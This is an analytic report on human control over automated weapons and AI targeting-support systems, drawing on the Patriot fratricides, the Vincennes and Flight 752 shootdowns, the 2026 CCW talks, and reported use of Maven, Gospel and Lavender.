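After the Tornado shootdown, batteries kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a second look before anything fired. Someone had to return a launcher to ready before the system could engage, which is the kind of deliberate manual step the 2000 paper recommends.

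The step failed on 2 April, when electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The missile's own seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to an F-18.

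The director had in effect approved an attack without knowing it. A manual step is a useful last check only if the person who takes it understands that it permits the weapon to fire. The same order could mean "prepare" or "fire" depending on a setting at other people's consoles, and the director either did not know the setting or did not remember it under pressure. The arrangement was stricter on paper than level 6, but it did not protect the F-18.

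An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considers that unfair and thinks the board judged with hindsight. Crews had learned to trust the system, and he doubts that anyone at the consoles knew an F-18 was involved.

The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called the rate of fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own side, "unacceptable" at 18% of engagements, or two out of eleven. The other nine appear to have been the Iraqi ballistic missiles that Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* counts as shot down by Patriots. If so, nine of the ten tracks that the batteries engaged as ballistic missiles were ballistic missiles, and the only one they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was a Tornado. Those numbers are tiny, but they support setting different levels of automation for different kinds of target. They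 don't show how likely a Patriot was to shoot at a passing friendly aircraft, because nobody counted the aircraft it left alone. On 25 March another battery mistakenly tracked an American F-16, whose pilot attacked the battery first.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. The task force also blamed poor identification systems and the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, it was "puzzled" that a known deficiency had never been thoroughly fixed.

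After the second loss, Patriot units could fire only with specific permission from the Air Force, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile attack is often over before such permission could arrive, so in his view the rule took the Patriot out of the fight. No more ballistic missiles came, so the rule was never tested against one.

Hawley concludes more broadly that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever its formal mode. His account is personal, and his own warnings went unheeded, but the RAF inquiry's criticism of the training supports him. He would keep automatic mode because, he argues, operators who insist on controlling each engagement could be overwhelmed when many missiles arrive at once. He wants crews with enough experience to know when to trust the system, and he says the Army still does not keep people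 in these jobs long enough to gain that experience.

### The USS Vincennes

Operators can also make the opposite mistake, misreading a situation when the system has it right. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correct data showing that the airliner was climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them.

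Bode and Watts describe how this may have happened. Aegis gave the aircraft the track number 4474, then automatically changed it to 4131 to match the number used by another ship, the USS Sides. The captain did not know about the change. The old number went to an American A-6 that was landing on a carrier. After that, anyone who asked for the height of track 4474 would have received the A-6's height.

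The crew of the Vincennes acted against correct data, and people often describe this as overriding the computer. But nobody seems to have looked at the aircraft's true altitude and rejected it. The officer responsible for air defence could have checked the display and didn't. Bode and Watts therefore dispute the usual diagnosis that the crew trusted the machine too little, and blame the difficulty of working with such a complicated system under stress. Several senior members of the crew were reportedly uneasy with the computerised side of their jobs.

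The circumstances also made an attack seem plausible. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. A year earlier, the captain of an American frigate, the USS Stark, had not fired on an Iraqi jet whose missiles then killed 37 of his sailors. The Navy had since given commanders more freedom to shoot. The airliner did not answer warnings, probably because its pilot was not listening on those channels. The decision to fire came four minutes after the airliner appeared on the radar.

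The captain made that decision himself. Aegis could not distinguish between types of aircraft, so people had to make that judgement. This places the decision at one of the lower levels of the scale, though the published accounts do not establish which. Without the captain's approval, the ship would not have fired. Holding fire by default protects an aircraft if the crew is inattentive, but not if the crew is convinced it is under attack.

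A person with the same data could reach a different conclusion. The Sides, which had no Aegis system, received the Vincennes's radar data through a link. Its captain did not fire, because the aircraft was not behaving like a fighter. His specialists recognised the aircraft's civilian transponder code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

Whether a higher level of automation would have saved the airliner depends on what the computer did with its information. A warning that the aircraft was climbing, which is a form of information analysis, might have helped a great deal and would have left the decision with the captain. Giving the decision to a system that could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter would have been much riskier.

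### Phalanx and Harpy

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships use as a last defence against missiles. It entered service in 1980, and by 2017 the manufacturer had built more than 850 for over twenty countries. It has a manual mode and an automatic mode, in which it can find, track and shoot at a target within limits that people have set beforehand.

If a crew member can stop the gun before it fires, automatic mode is at level 6. Whether there is time to do so depends on the target's speed. Bode and Watts give a range of around 15 kilometres for this class of weapon. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers that distance in 50 seconds, and one at 1,000 metres per second covers it in 15. Detecting the missile and aiming take up part of that time. Against the faster missile, the gun may start firing before a crew member has looked up and understood the alert, in which case the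 mode is in effect at level 7.

Official statements do not settle which level applies to the Phalanx. In 2014 a British minister told the House of Lords that a human has to authorise weapons release even with the Phalanx. He may have meant that someone approves each engagement (level 5), or that someone gives permission once by switching on automatic mode (level 6 or 7 for every shot that follows). British military doctrine from 2017 describes a Phalanx destroying incoming rockets automatically in self-defence.

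The Phalanx comes close to what the German researchers had in mind for level 7. The threat is minutes or seconds away, the gun protects the ship that carries it, and its normal targets have nobody on board. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, has accepted on similar grounds that such systems seem to remain under meaningful human control. Those grounds are weaker when a crew uses the gun against small boats, which usually have people on board.

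The Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into it. People choose when and where to launch the Harpy, but it finds the particular radar by itself. Bode and Watts think that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist, with the Harpy as the one possible exception.

If nobody can intervene after launch, the Harpy's choice of that radar is at level 7 or higher. The exact level depends on how the particular version communicates with its operators. If it reports each attack, it is at level 7. If it has no radio link, it can't report anything or receive an order to stop, which puts the final attack near level 10, even though its operators made all the earlier decisions. A version that showed its target to an operator and allowed time to cancel the attack would be at level 6.

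The consequences of an error also differ. A Phalanx operator is beside the gun and sees what it does, whereas someone who launches a Harpy may have to predict, perhaps hours ahead, which radars will be transmitting in an area and who will own them.

### Twenty-eight air defence systems

To look for a pattern, Bode and Watts catalogued 28 air defence systems used in at least 60 countries. Of these, 11 defend ships or bases at short range, 11 protect larger areas and six defend against ballistic missiles. For each system, they described which parts of finding and attacking a target it can do automatically, and how upgrades had changed this since the 1970s.

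Bode and Watts found that automation had grown gradually through successive upgrades, and that crews had moved from controlling the weapons to supervising them. They describe the remaining job as minimal and at the same time impossibly complex, because the operator has little to do for most of a watch and may then have seconds to understand and correct a system that has been handling everything. A general investigating the Patriot losses had described the job to Hawley's laboratory as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic.

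Bode and Watts collected the reported times between detecting a target and engaging it in automatic mode, which roughly indicate how long people have to intervene. The time is around six seconds for five of the short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper and the Pantsir-S1, and nine to ten seconds for the Russian S-400, which can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. People involved in designing India's missile defence system say a human may be needed only to abort an interception, which would make it a level 6 design.

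Manufacturers have a reason to advertise these times, which show how fast a system can be but not how long an operator usually has. A battery that detects an aircraft 60 kilometres away may be able to fire within ten seconds, but it may also be able to wait several minutes. The figures are most informative about threats that appear at close range, where the crew needs the shortest possible reaction.

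Bode and Watts acknowledge other limits of the catalogue. They relied on public material such as manufacturers' brochures, government fact sheets and news reports. Companies may exaggerate what a product can do by itself, and armed forces rarely publish failed tests or their rules of engagement. Crews may also use a weapon that can fire automatically only in manual mode for its whole service life. Bode and Watts call the entries indicative rather than definite, so the catalogue is better evidence of what the 28 systems can do than of the level at which crews operate them.

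For evidence on how people supervise these systems, they rely on five incidents in which air defences destroyed an airliner or a friendly aircraft, including the Vincennes and the two Patriot cases. Studying failures is a sensible way to learn how supervision breaks down, but it can't show how often that happens, because operators who correctly cancel an attack seldom appear in the news.

The formal level of automation may matter little when time is short. In January 2020, hours after Iran had fired missiles at bases housing American troops, an Iranian Tor-M1 battery near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile. The operator tried to get permission from superiors but could not reach them, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar.

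Nobody outside Iran knows which mode the Tor-M1 was in. Bode and Watts think it was manual, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have classified it as one. If they are right, the system would not have fired unless the operator acted, and the failed call to headquarters was a reason not to fire. The operator fired after hearing several times that cruise missiles were on their way.

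Bode and Watts want international law to require that the people who supervise such weapons understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to question the computer's choice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked the wider picture of the airspace and had been trained to trust the system. A rule that required only their approval would not have fixed either problem.

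## How weapon autonomy has been classified

Diplomats and officials who write rules for weapons rarely use the ten levels. They use two to five categories, most of which are defined by whose consent an attack needs. These categories usually leave out who drew up the options and how many of them the operator saw.

### What "in the loop" leaves out

A rule that requires a human in the loop permits any level from 1, where the operator thinks of every response unaided, to 5, where the operator only approves the computer's suggestion.

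The difference can affect what people decide. Every participant in the sensor-to-shooter experiment was in the loop, but the more reliable aid's mistakes harmed decisions more when it proposed pairings than when it only gave facts. An official who knows only that a human was in the loop can't tell which kind of aid the operator had, or whether software had removed an option before the operator saw the options.

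The other two phrases are also coarse. "On the loop" covers both an operator with six seconds to cancel an attack and one with several minutes. "Out of the loop" covers both a crew that is told of every launch immediately and one that is never told.

The meaning of "loop" is often unclear. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI, notes that it can refer to anything from high-level strategy to a single task in real time, and that human involvement can change during an operation. A commander who switches a Patriot battery to automatic mode is in the loop for that decision, while the crew is only on the loop for each shot that follows.

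DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the US Department of Defense should evaluate AI by how and to what extent people keep control over a process or system, and stop evaluating it by whether a human is in or on the loop. Evaluators could then consider short lists and recommendations, but they would need much more time than they do to check whether somebody has to press a button.

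### Sharkey's five levels of human control

Noel Sharkey's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* proposed a scheme that is more detailed than the loop phrases but has half as many levels as Table I. Sharkey chairs the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group of experts, which submitted the guidelines to the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons in April 2018.

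| Sharkey's level | Arrangement | His verdict | Nearest of the ten levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | 1 |
| 2 | The program lists targets and a human chooses | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | 2 and 3 |
| 3 | The program selects a target and a human must approve | Unacceptable | 5 |
| 4 | The program selects a target and a human has a restricted time to veto | Unacceptable | 6 |
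| 5 | The program selects a target and attacks without human involvement | Unacceptable | 7 to 10 |

Sharkey bases his verdicts on a distinction between deliberative and automatic reasoning. Deliberative reasoning is slow and needs attention and memory, so stress or hurry easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning is fast, but people who rely on it suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, accept suggestions readily and fail to consider what evidence is missing. They may take a man firing a rifle for an enemy, when a look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf to protect his goats. Sharkey wants arrangements that give people a chance to deliberate.

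Sharkey's level 1 requires more than level 1 of Table I, which requires only that the computer give no help. The human must know the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, be able to notice changes since it was planned, take an active part, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might harm, and be able to call it off quickly. If Bode and Watts are right that the Iranian Tor-M1 crew was operating manually, the system may have been near the bottom of the ten-level scale. An operator with ten seconds to decide and no contact with headquarters would still have fallen far short of Sharkey's requirements.

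At his level 2, Sharkey warns that people may accept the top entry of a ranked list unless they have the time and attention to consider the others. He does not ask whether the list is complete, so his level 2 covers both the full list and the short list, which Table I puts at separate levels. His list also contains only targets, so a further radio warning would not appear on it, although he expects the human to consider whether any of the listed attacks is necessary.

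He objects to approval because of automation bias. He cites work by Cummings on redirecting Tomahawk missiles and says its operators were working at his level 3. That does not fit the experiment Cummings and Guerlain reported, in which students saw every candidate missile, with the best one marked, and circled their own choice. Their result is evidence about ranked lists, which belong to the level he would conditionally accept.

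The West Point and drone experiments suggest that how well human approval works as a safeguard depends a good deal on whether the operator can check the system's advice. "Unacceptable" may be the right label when the operator has only an approval button, but it is too sweeping when the operator also has a separate source of information and time to use it.

Sharkey rejects the veto for psychological and legal reasons. He argues that an attack that goes ahead unless someone objects undermines the presumptions in the laws of war that protect civilians. His example is the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, which he dates to 2004 and attributes to the demands of a fast veto. But the battery that hit the Tornado may have needed its crew's approval to fire. He rejects his level 5 because the weapon selects its target and applies force without human involvement.

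Sharkey writes that he adapted the levels from the literature on human supervisory control, and he refers readers to his earlier chapter, *Staying in the loop* (2016), for fuller references. That chapter presents the classification as a way to replace talk of autonomy and semi-autonomy with levels of supervisory control. The notes to the guidelines mention neither the 2000 paper nor Sheridan and Verplank's report, but Sharkey very probably worked from the 2000 table or a copy of it. The phrase "restricted time to veto" matches the 2000 version of level 6 almost word for word, whereas in the 1978 version the human had plenty of time.

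His version has no separate place for level 4, where the system makes a single suggestion that the operator is free to ignore. It also drops the differences in reporting among levels 7 to 10. Those differences matter little to someone deciding whether to permit a weapon, but level 4 matters more because Parasuraman and colleagues set it as the highest level for risky decisions.

### Letting the requirement vary with the weapon

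Many states have endorsed *meaningful human control* without agreeing on what makes control meaningful. The British organisation Article 36 began circulating the idea in 2013 and wanted the law to require such control over each attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, attribute the idea's success partly to its vagueness, which helped governments with different positions to keep talking. It also let them discuss what people must do without first agreeing on where automation ends and autonomy begins.

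In 2019, Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini tried to specify what the phrase means. They began with three arguments against weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Such weapons might fail to distinguish civilians from combatants or to keep harm to civilians proportionate. The weapons might also do something that would be a war crime if a person did it, while everyone involved could plausibly deny the knowledge or intent needed for a conviction. Finally, they would leave decisions about life and death to something that is not a moral agent, which the two writers regard as an affront to human dignity.

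The human has a different job in each argument: catching the machine's failures before they hurt civilians, being answerable, or making the decision as a moral agent.

In their view, no single arrangement does all this for every weapon. Having commanders exercise control when they plan an attack, as the Dutch government had proposed, may work for a fixed target known in advance, but not for a weapon that searches for targets after launch, since civilians may have moved into the area by then. A strict rule against any autonomy would forbid the Phalanx and similar defences against shells and rockets, although hardly anyone has disputed that these defences are lawful.

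Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if–then" rules. The "if" part describes the mission, the target, the place, and how the weapon works. The "then" part sets the human's role, using a slightly modified version of Sharkey's five levels.

| Situation | Least human control they would accept |
|---|---|
| Anything without an agreed exception | A human selects the target or chooses among alternatives (Sharkey's levels 1 and 2) |
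| Targets that people chose during planning | A human approves (3) |
| People or crewed targets in places without civilians, such as the high seas | A human approves (3) |
| Purely defensive weapons, as used against shells and rockets | A human supervises and can override (4) |
| Weapons that loiter, swarm or learn | A strong reason to return to levels 1 and 2 |

They consider full autonomy incompatible with meaningful human control unless the weapon is so tightly limited in time and space that people have in effect chosen the targets. Their example is a salvo of missiles fired at one line of tanks. The missiles divide the tanks among themselves, which looks like full autonomy, but the person who launched them chose that line of tanks. They do not make the same exception for the British Brimstone missile when it searches a whole area for targets. They note that the rules of engagement in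 Afghanistan prohibited an early Brimstone that could work only in that way, and that in 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version that let a human pick the target with a laser.

Their level 4 changes Sharkey's scheme by letting the human override the computer's choices and abort the attack, with no mention of a restricted time. This covers a supervisor who stops a missile in flight, a case missing from Table I. They cite Sharkey's chapter but not the 2000 paper, so any influence from Table I is indirect.

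The exception for defensive weapons is the most doubtful part of the proposal, because it depends on the weapon identifying its targets correctly. The Patriot was defending a site when it shot down the Tornado. Even limiting the exception to incoming missiles would not have saved the crew, because the computer had classified the aircraft as a missile.

Sharkey would object to the second and third rows of the table because he rejects approval altogether. Amoroso and Tamburrini would answer by teaching operators about automation bias and the conditions in which the weapon performs badly, and by designing the machine to present its data and reasons in terms a person can understand. They conceded in 2019 that deep neural networks mostly could not do this, and that some defences have to respond too fast for anyone to follow an explanation.

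Rules of this kind would also be hard to negotiate and to check. Governments would have to agree on exceptions for particular models and uses, and a crew can switch a weapon's mode without a foreign inspector seeing it. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that states announce which exceptions they rely on. They also cite a proposal that states keep records of every engagement, which an international body would examine when it has evidence of a violation. A uniform ban would be simpler to write, but inspectors would still not see crews change modes.

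### Two British approaches

In 2017, the UK Ministry of Defence defined autonomous systems much more strictly, requiring them to be able to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action to bring about a desired state. This definition concerns the machine's understanding rather than the division of work between machine and operator, so it does not correspond to any row of Table I, and the ministry did not derive it from the scale. A Harpy that nobody can recall may be near level 10, but it would not qualify, because it matches radar signals and cannot understand its commander's intent. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that in 2018 a House of Lords committee called the definition "out of step" with international usage.

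A definition like this can make a policy look stricter than it is. *Principles into Practice* quotes Britain's position that it has no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and is not developing any. But Britain uses the Phalanx, which attacks incoming missiles by itself in automatic mode. Both can be true if "fully autonomous" means more than choosing a target and firing at it.

Robert Taylor, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, presented a scheme for a pilot's computer assistant that looks much more like Table I. In one setting, the pilot does everything. In the other five, the assistant advises when asked, advises unprompted, acts once the pilot authorises it, acts unless the pilot revokes the action, or acts automatically until the pilot interrupts. The middle three of those five resemble levels 4, 5 and 6. Table I has no row for advice on request, although the 1978 scale included the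 human's request for options among its elementary acts.

### Official definitions

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, is the American policy on autonomous weapons and replaced a 2012 version. It calls a weapon system autonomous if, once switched on, the system can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the new version changed this definition only by removing the word "human" before "operator", which makes little difference because the new text defines an operator as a person.

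A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly equates this category with having a human in the loop. In 2026, the White House told the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days, so anyone applying these definitions should check for a later version.

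The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly the same test. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, its sensors trigger the attack when something matches a general profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The weapon can be crude and need not use AI, so mines count. The UN guidance that JURIST cites also refers to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention.

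All three definitions place the boundary between levels 5 and 6, because an approval is a human intervention and an unused veto is not. Douer and Meyer's formula gave those two arrangements the same score whenever the operator has time to respond, so it does not measure the difference on which the legal boundary depends.

A weapon that can attack on its own counts as autonomous even if a human supervisor can intervene. The American definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), explicitly includes "operator-supervised" autonomous weapons. The ICRC includes close-in guns such as the Phalanx, or at least their automatic modes, and notes that humans supervise almost all current autonomous weapons and can intervene.

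The Pentagon requires a senior review for some autonomous weapons rather than banning them, and it exempts certain supervised ones from that review. Breaking Defense reports that the exemptions in the 2023 directive include weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, provided that they attack equipment and not people. The Pentagon requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" for all weapons. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the phrase is deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

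The boundary is blurred because "select" can refer to one object or to a group. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a swarm of drones sent to attack a particular tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then hunt for them one by one, it is unclear whether they are still attacking a group that the operator selected. Sheridan and Verplank's scale is limited to a single decisive step, but this attack involves more than one. A human chose the formation, and software then chooses the individual tanks at level 7 or above.

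A second difficulty is that a weapon may be able to do more than its owner allows. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to attack. According to Just Security, the drone reportedly works as a semi-autonomous weapon but could be an autonomous one. A definition based on what a weapon "can" do would depend on its hardware and software, whereas a level on the ten-level scale describes one way of using them.

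Systems that only give advice, at levels 2 to 4, fall outside these definitions because they do not engage targets. The ICRC leaves decision support systems out of its paper on autonomous weapons for this reason, along with weapons whose autonomy is limited to navigation or to locking on to a target someone has already chosen. But in a separate guide to military AI, the ICRC lists decision support alongside autonomous weapons among the uses that worry it most.

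A computer can filter targets, rank them and propose one without the weapon being classified as autonomous. If the operator accepts every proposal within a few seconds, the result may be hard to distinguish from level 6, but the classification does not change.

The ICRC also objects to saying that a weapon "decides". It argues that, in law, a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. In Table I, the computer decides everything at level 10. These positions can be reconciled because Table I covers a single step, while the ICRC is referring to the earlier step in which a person activated the weapon.

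### The 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for categories such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block a decision the rest support. In September 2026, their expert group agreed on a "set of elements" for a possible instrument on autonomous weapons.

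Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama asked for 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol the same year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). A Peruvian ambassador who was to chair one of the conference's committees then suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028, with a draft protocol at the end. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, saw evidence of broad support in a UN vote on 29 October, when 163 countries backed a resolution on the subject.

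The review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with the longer timetable but no commitment to a protocol. JURIST reports that the expert group has until 2028 to draw up an international instrument, and that states will decide only afterwards whether it binds them. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". Ziegler (2026) was less positive in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

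Supporters of a treaty argue that the existing laws of war did not anticipate automated targeting. In March, the ICRC (2026) stressed that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot know in advance exactly whom or what it will strike. Armed forces have so far mostly used these weapons against military objects, such as missiles and radars, in places without civilians. But the ICRC sees them investing in more offensive weapons and a wider range of targets. It wants a treaty that bans some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest before the present limits weaken. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

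The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia contends that existing law already governs these weapons and that the talks must weigh humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The ICRC agrees that existing law applies and adds that it already prohibits some autonomous weapons, so the disagreement is over whether general principles are clear enough for a commander to know what is allowed. The care that armed forces already take suggests that they can restrain themselves without a treaty, but also that a treaty could require such restraint without depriving them of the defences they now use.

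Supporters of binding limits could take the negotiations elsewhere, as governments did for the ban on anti-personnel mines, a possibility Amoroso and Tamburrini raised in 2019. Without the consensus rule, a willing majority could adopt limits quickly. But neither the United States nor Russia joined the mine ban, and a treaty on autonomous weapons without them would leave out two of the countries whose weapons are most important to cover.

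## AI systems that propose targets

The main definitions of autonomous weapons leave out software that finds possible targets and shows them to a person who decides whether to attack. The United States has used such software in thousands of strikes. According to Blanchard and Bruun's study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), decision support systems can describe a situation, predict what may happen next or recommend an action. One system can do all of these, so it may need a separate rating for each decision it affects.

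Outsiders know these systems mainly from sellers' demonstrations, official statements and interviews with anonymous officers. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, warn that it is hard to identify a system's precise role in a particular attack without privileged access. Outsiders can often give only a range of levels of automation for a system.

### The Maven Smart System

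The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts the project's AI detections on a map with data from many other sources. By March 2026 every American regional command was using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

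The fullest public account of how Maven works is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Maven automates much of information acquisition. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024, including drones and satellites. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, says analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Public descriptions do not show whether Maven also decides where to point the sensors.

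In information analysis, computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in live video, and human analysts check the labels. This is highlighting, since the rest of the picture stays visible. But Maven exists partly because there was far more video than anyone could watch, so in practice analysts may never look at footage without boxes. Large language models (LLMs), which work with text, can also search thousands of detections for patterns over time. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* cites Bloomberg's reporting on an older test in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The system has changed a great deal since then, so those figures are a poor guide to its present performance.

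For decision and action selection, a user can pick a detected target and ask which aircraft or other weapons could strike it. The software proposes and ranks candidates, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. This stage is at level 2 if the software lists every available weapon, level 3 if it lists only a few, and level 4 if it recommends one as the best. Users can probably work at more than one of these levels.

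Action implementation is also partly automatic, because the user can order the strike from the same screen and then watch the result. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that a military could automate Palantir's software further, so that an operator approves a target and the system connects the sensor to the weapon. That would be level 5. In one example, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. This could be called level 4 because the pilot still fires, but a pilot who has not seen the evidence about the target can do little more than approve. Palantir's representatives gave these examples in May 2026, and they show what the company offers, but not whether American forces had set Maven up this way in Iran.

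### Maven in the war against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. With Maven's help, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the number reached 13,000 within a month. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) states that Maven supported almost all of the American strikes.

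A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but each review may have taken longer because many people can work in parallel and prepare targets in advance. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of targets for a war with Iran (The Business Standard, *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*). Still, Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check that targets were legitimate.

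On the first morning, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. President Trump later said "I don't think it was us", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But Pentagon officials familiar with an unpublished internal investigation told Bloomberg that two American Tomahawk missiles had hit the school and its grounds.

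Kalinin (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, summarises what those officials said. Military intelligence had for years listed the site as belonging to Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images had shown for almost a decade that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military compound. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main database, which planners used to choose targets. Some staff at Central Command expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence on its own. If they took the absence of a warning to mean that the data were sound, they made an error of omission, the less studied form of automation bias.

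Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software had caused the strike. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter that draws on the same investigation, adds that Palantir later gave Maven a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies people missed. This suggests that such a check was technically possible, though it doesn't prove that the software was at fault in February.

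Accounts differ on how the school became a target. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). An anonymous source told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the building had been on the list as a factory and that someone had approved it as a target. The source did not say who or what first put it on the list. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

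If people had put the school on the list, Maven passed on their mistake, and it failed at information analysis. If the software picked the site from the database and proposed it, it also failed at decision and action selection, at level 3 or 4. If Petraeus is right, a rule requiring a human in the loop would not have prevented the strike in either case.

There was also no check outside the software. According to Kalinin, Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site beforehand.

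### Gospel and Lavender

Israel has reportedly used several such systems in Gaza. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) recommends targets, mostly buildings, from combined intelligence. The Israeli military wrote on its website in 2023 that the system gives its recommendation to a human analyst, who also identifies a target, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's identification. Blanchard and Bruun note that a person formally authorises each strike, but that the process reportedly aims to produce recommendations rapidly, with as little friction as possible between recommendation and attack. The Gospel is at level 4 if it gives the analyst one building at a time, and at level 3 if the analyst chooses from a short list.

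Lavender concerns people and is more sharply disputed. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, drawing on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it used surveillance data to score Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

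According to the officers, the army checked a few hundred names by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then let its staff rely on the list. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to make sure the person was a man. If that rate had held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake.

The Israeli military rejected this description and said that it did not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone was one. It described what the officers called Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack. It said its analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that the target met the conditions in international law and the military's own directives.

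The military's reply gave no review time, so it does not directly contradict the figure of 20 seconds. A requirement to examine each target is also weak evidence of how long people spent doing so in the first weeks of a war. But the figure comes from anonymous officers, and practice may have varied between units and over time. The accounts are partly compatible, because officers could have used a cross-referencing database as a target list, whatever its official purpose.

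Another system, *Where's Daddy?*, reportedly used mobile phone locations to alert operators when a person they had already chosen as a target arrived at a particular place. It automated information functions, but its alerts also prompted operators to attack at that time and place.

| Function | Maven | Gospel | Lavender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Combines feeds from drones, satellites and other sources | Combines intelligence; few details are public | Draws on surveillance data about residents |
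| Information analysis | Labels objects and finds patterns | Identifies possible targets, mostly buildings | Scores people (officers) or cross-references records (military) |
| Decision and action selection | Levels 2 to 4, with level 5 on offer | Level 3 or 4 | Level 3 or 4 (officers), or level 1 (military) |
| Action implementation | Can pass on an order to strike | People carry out the strike | People carry out the strike |

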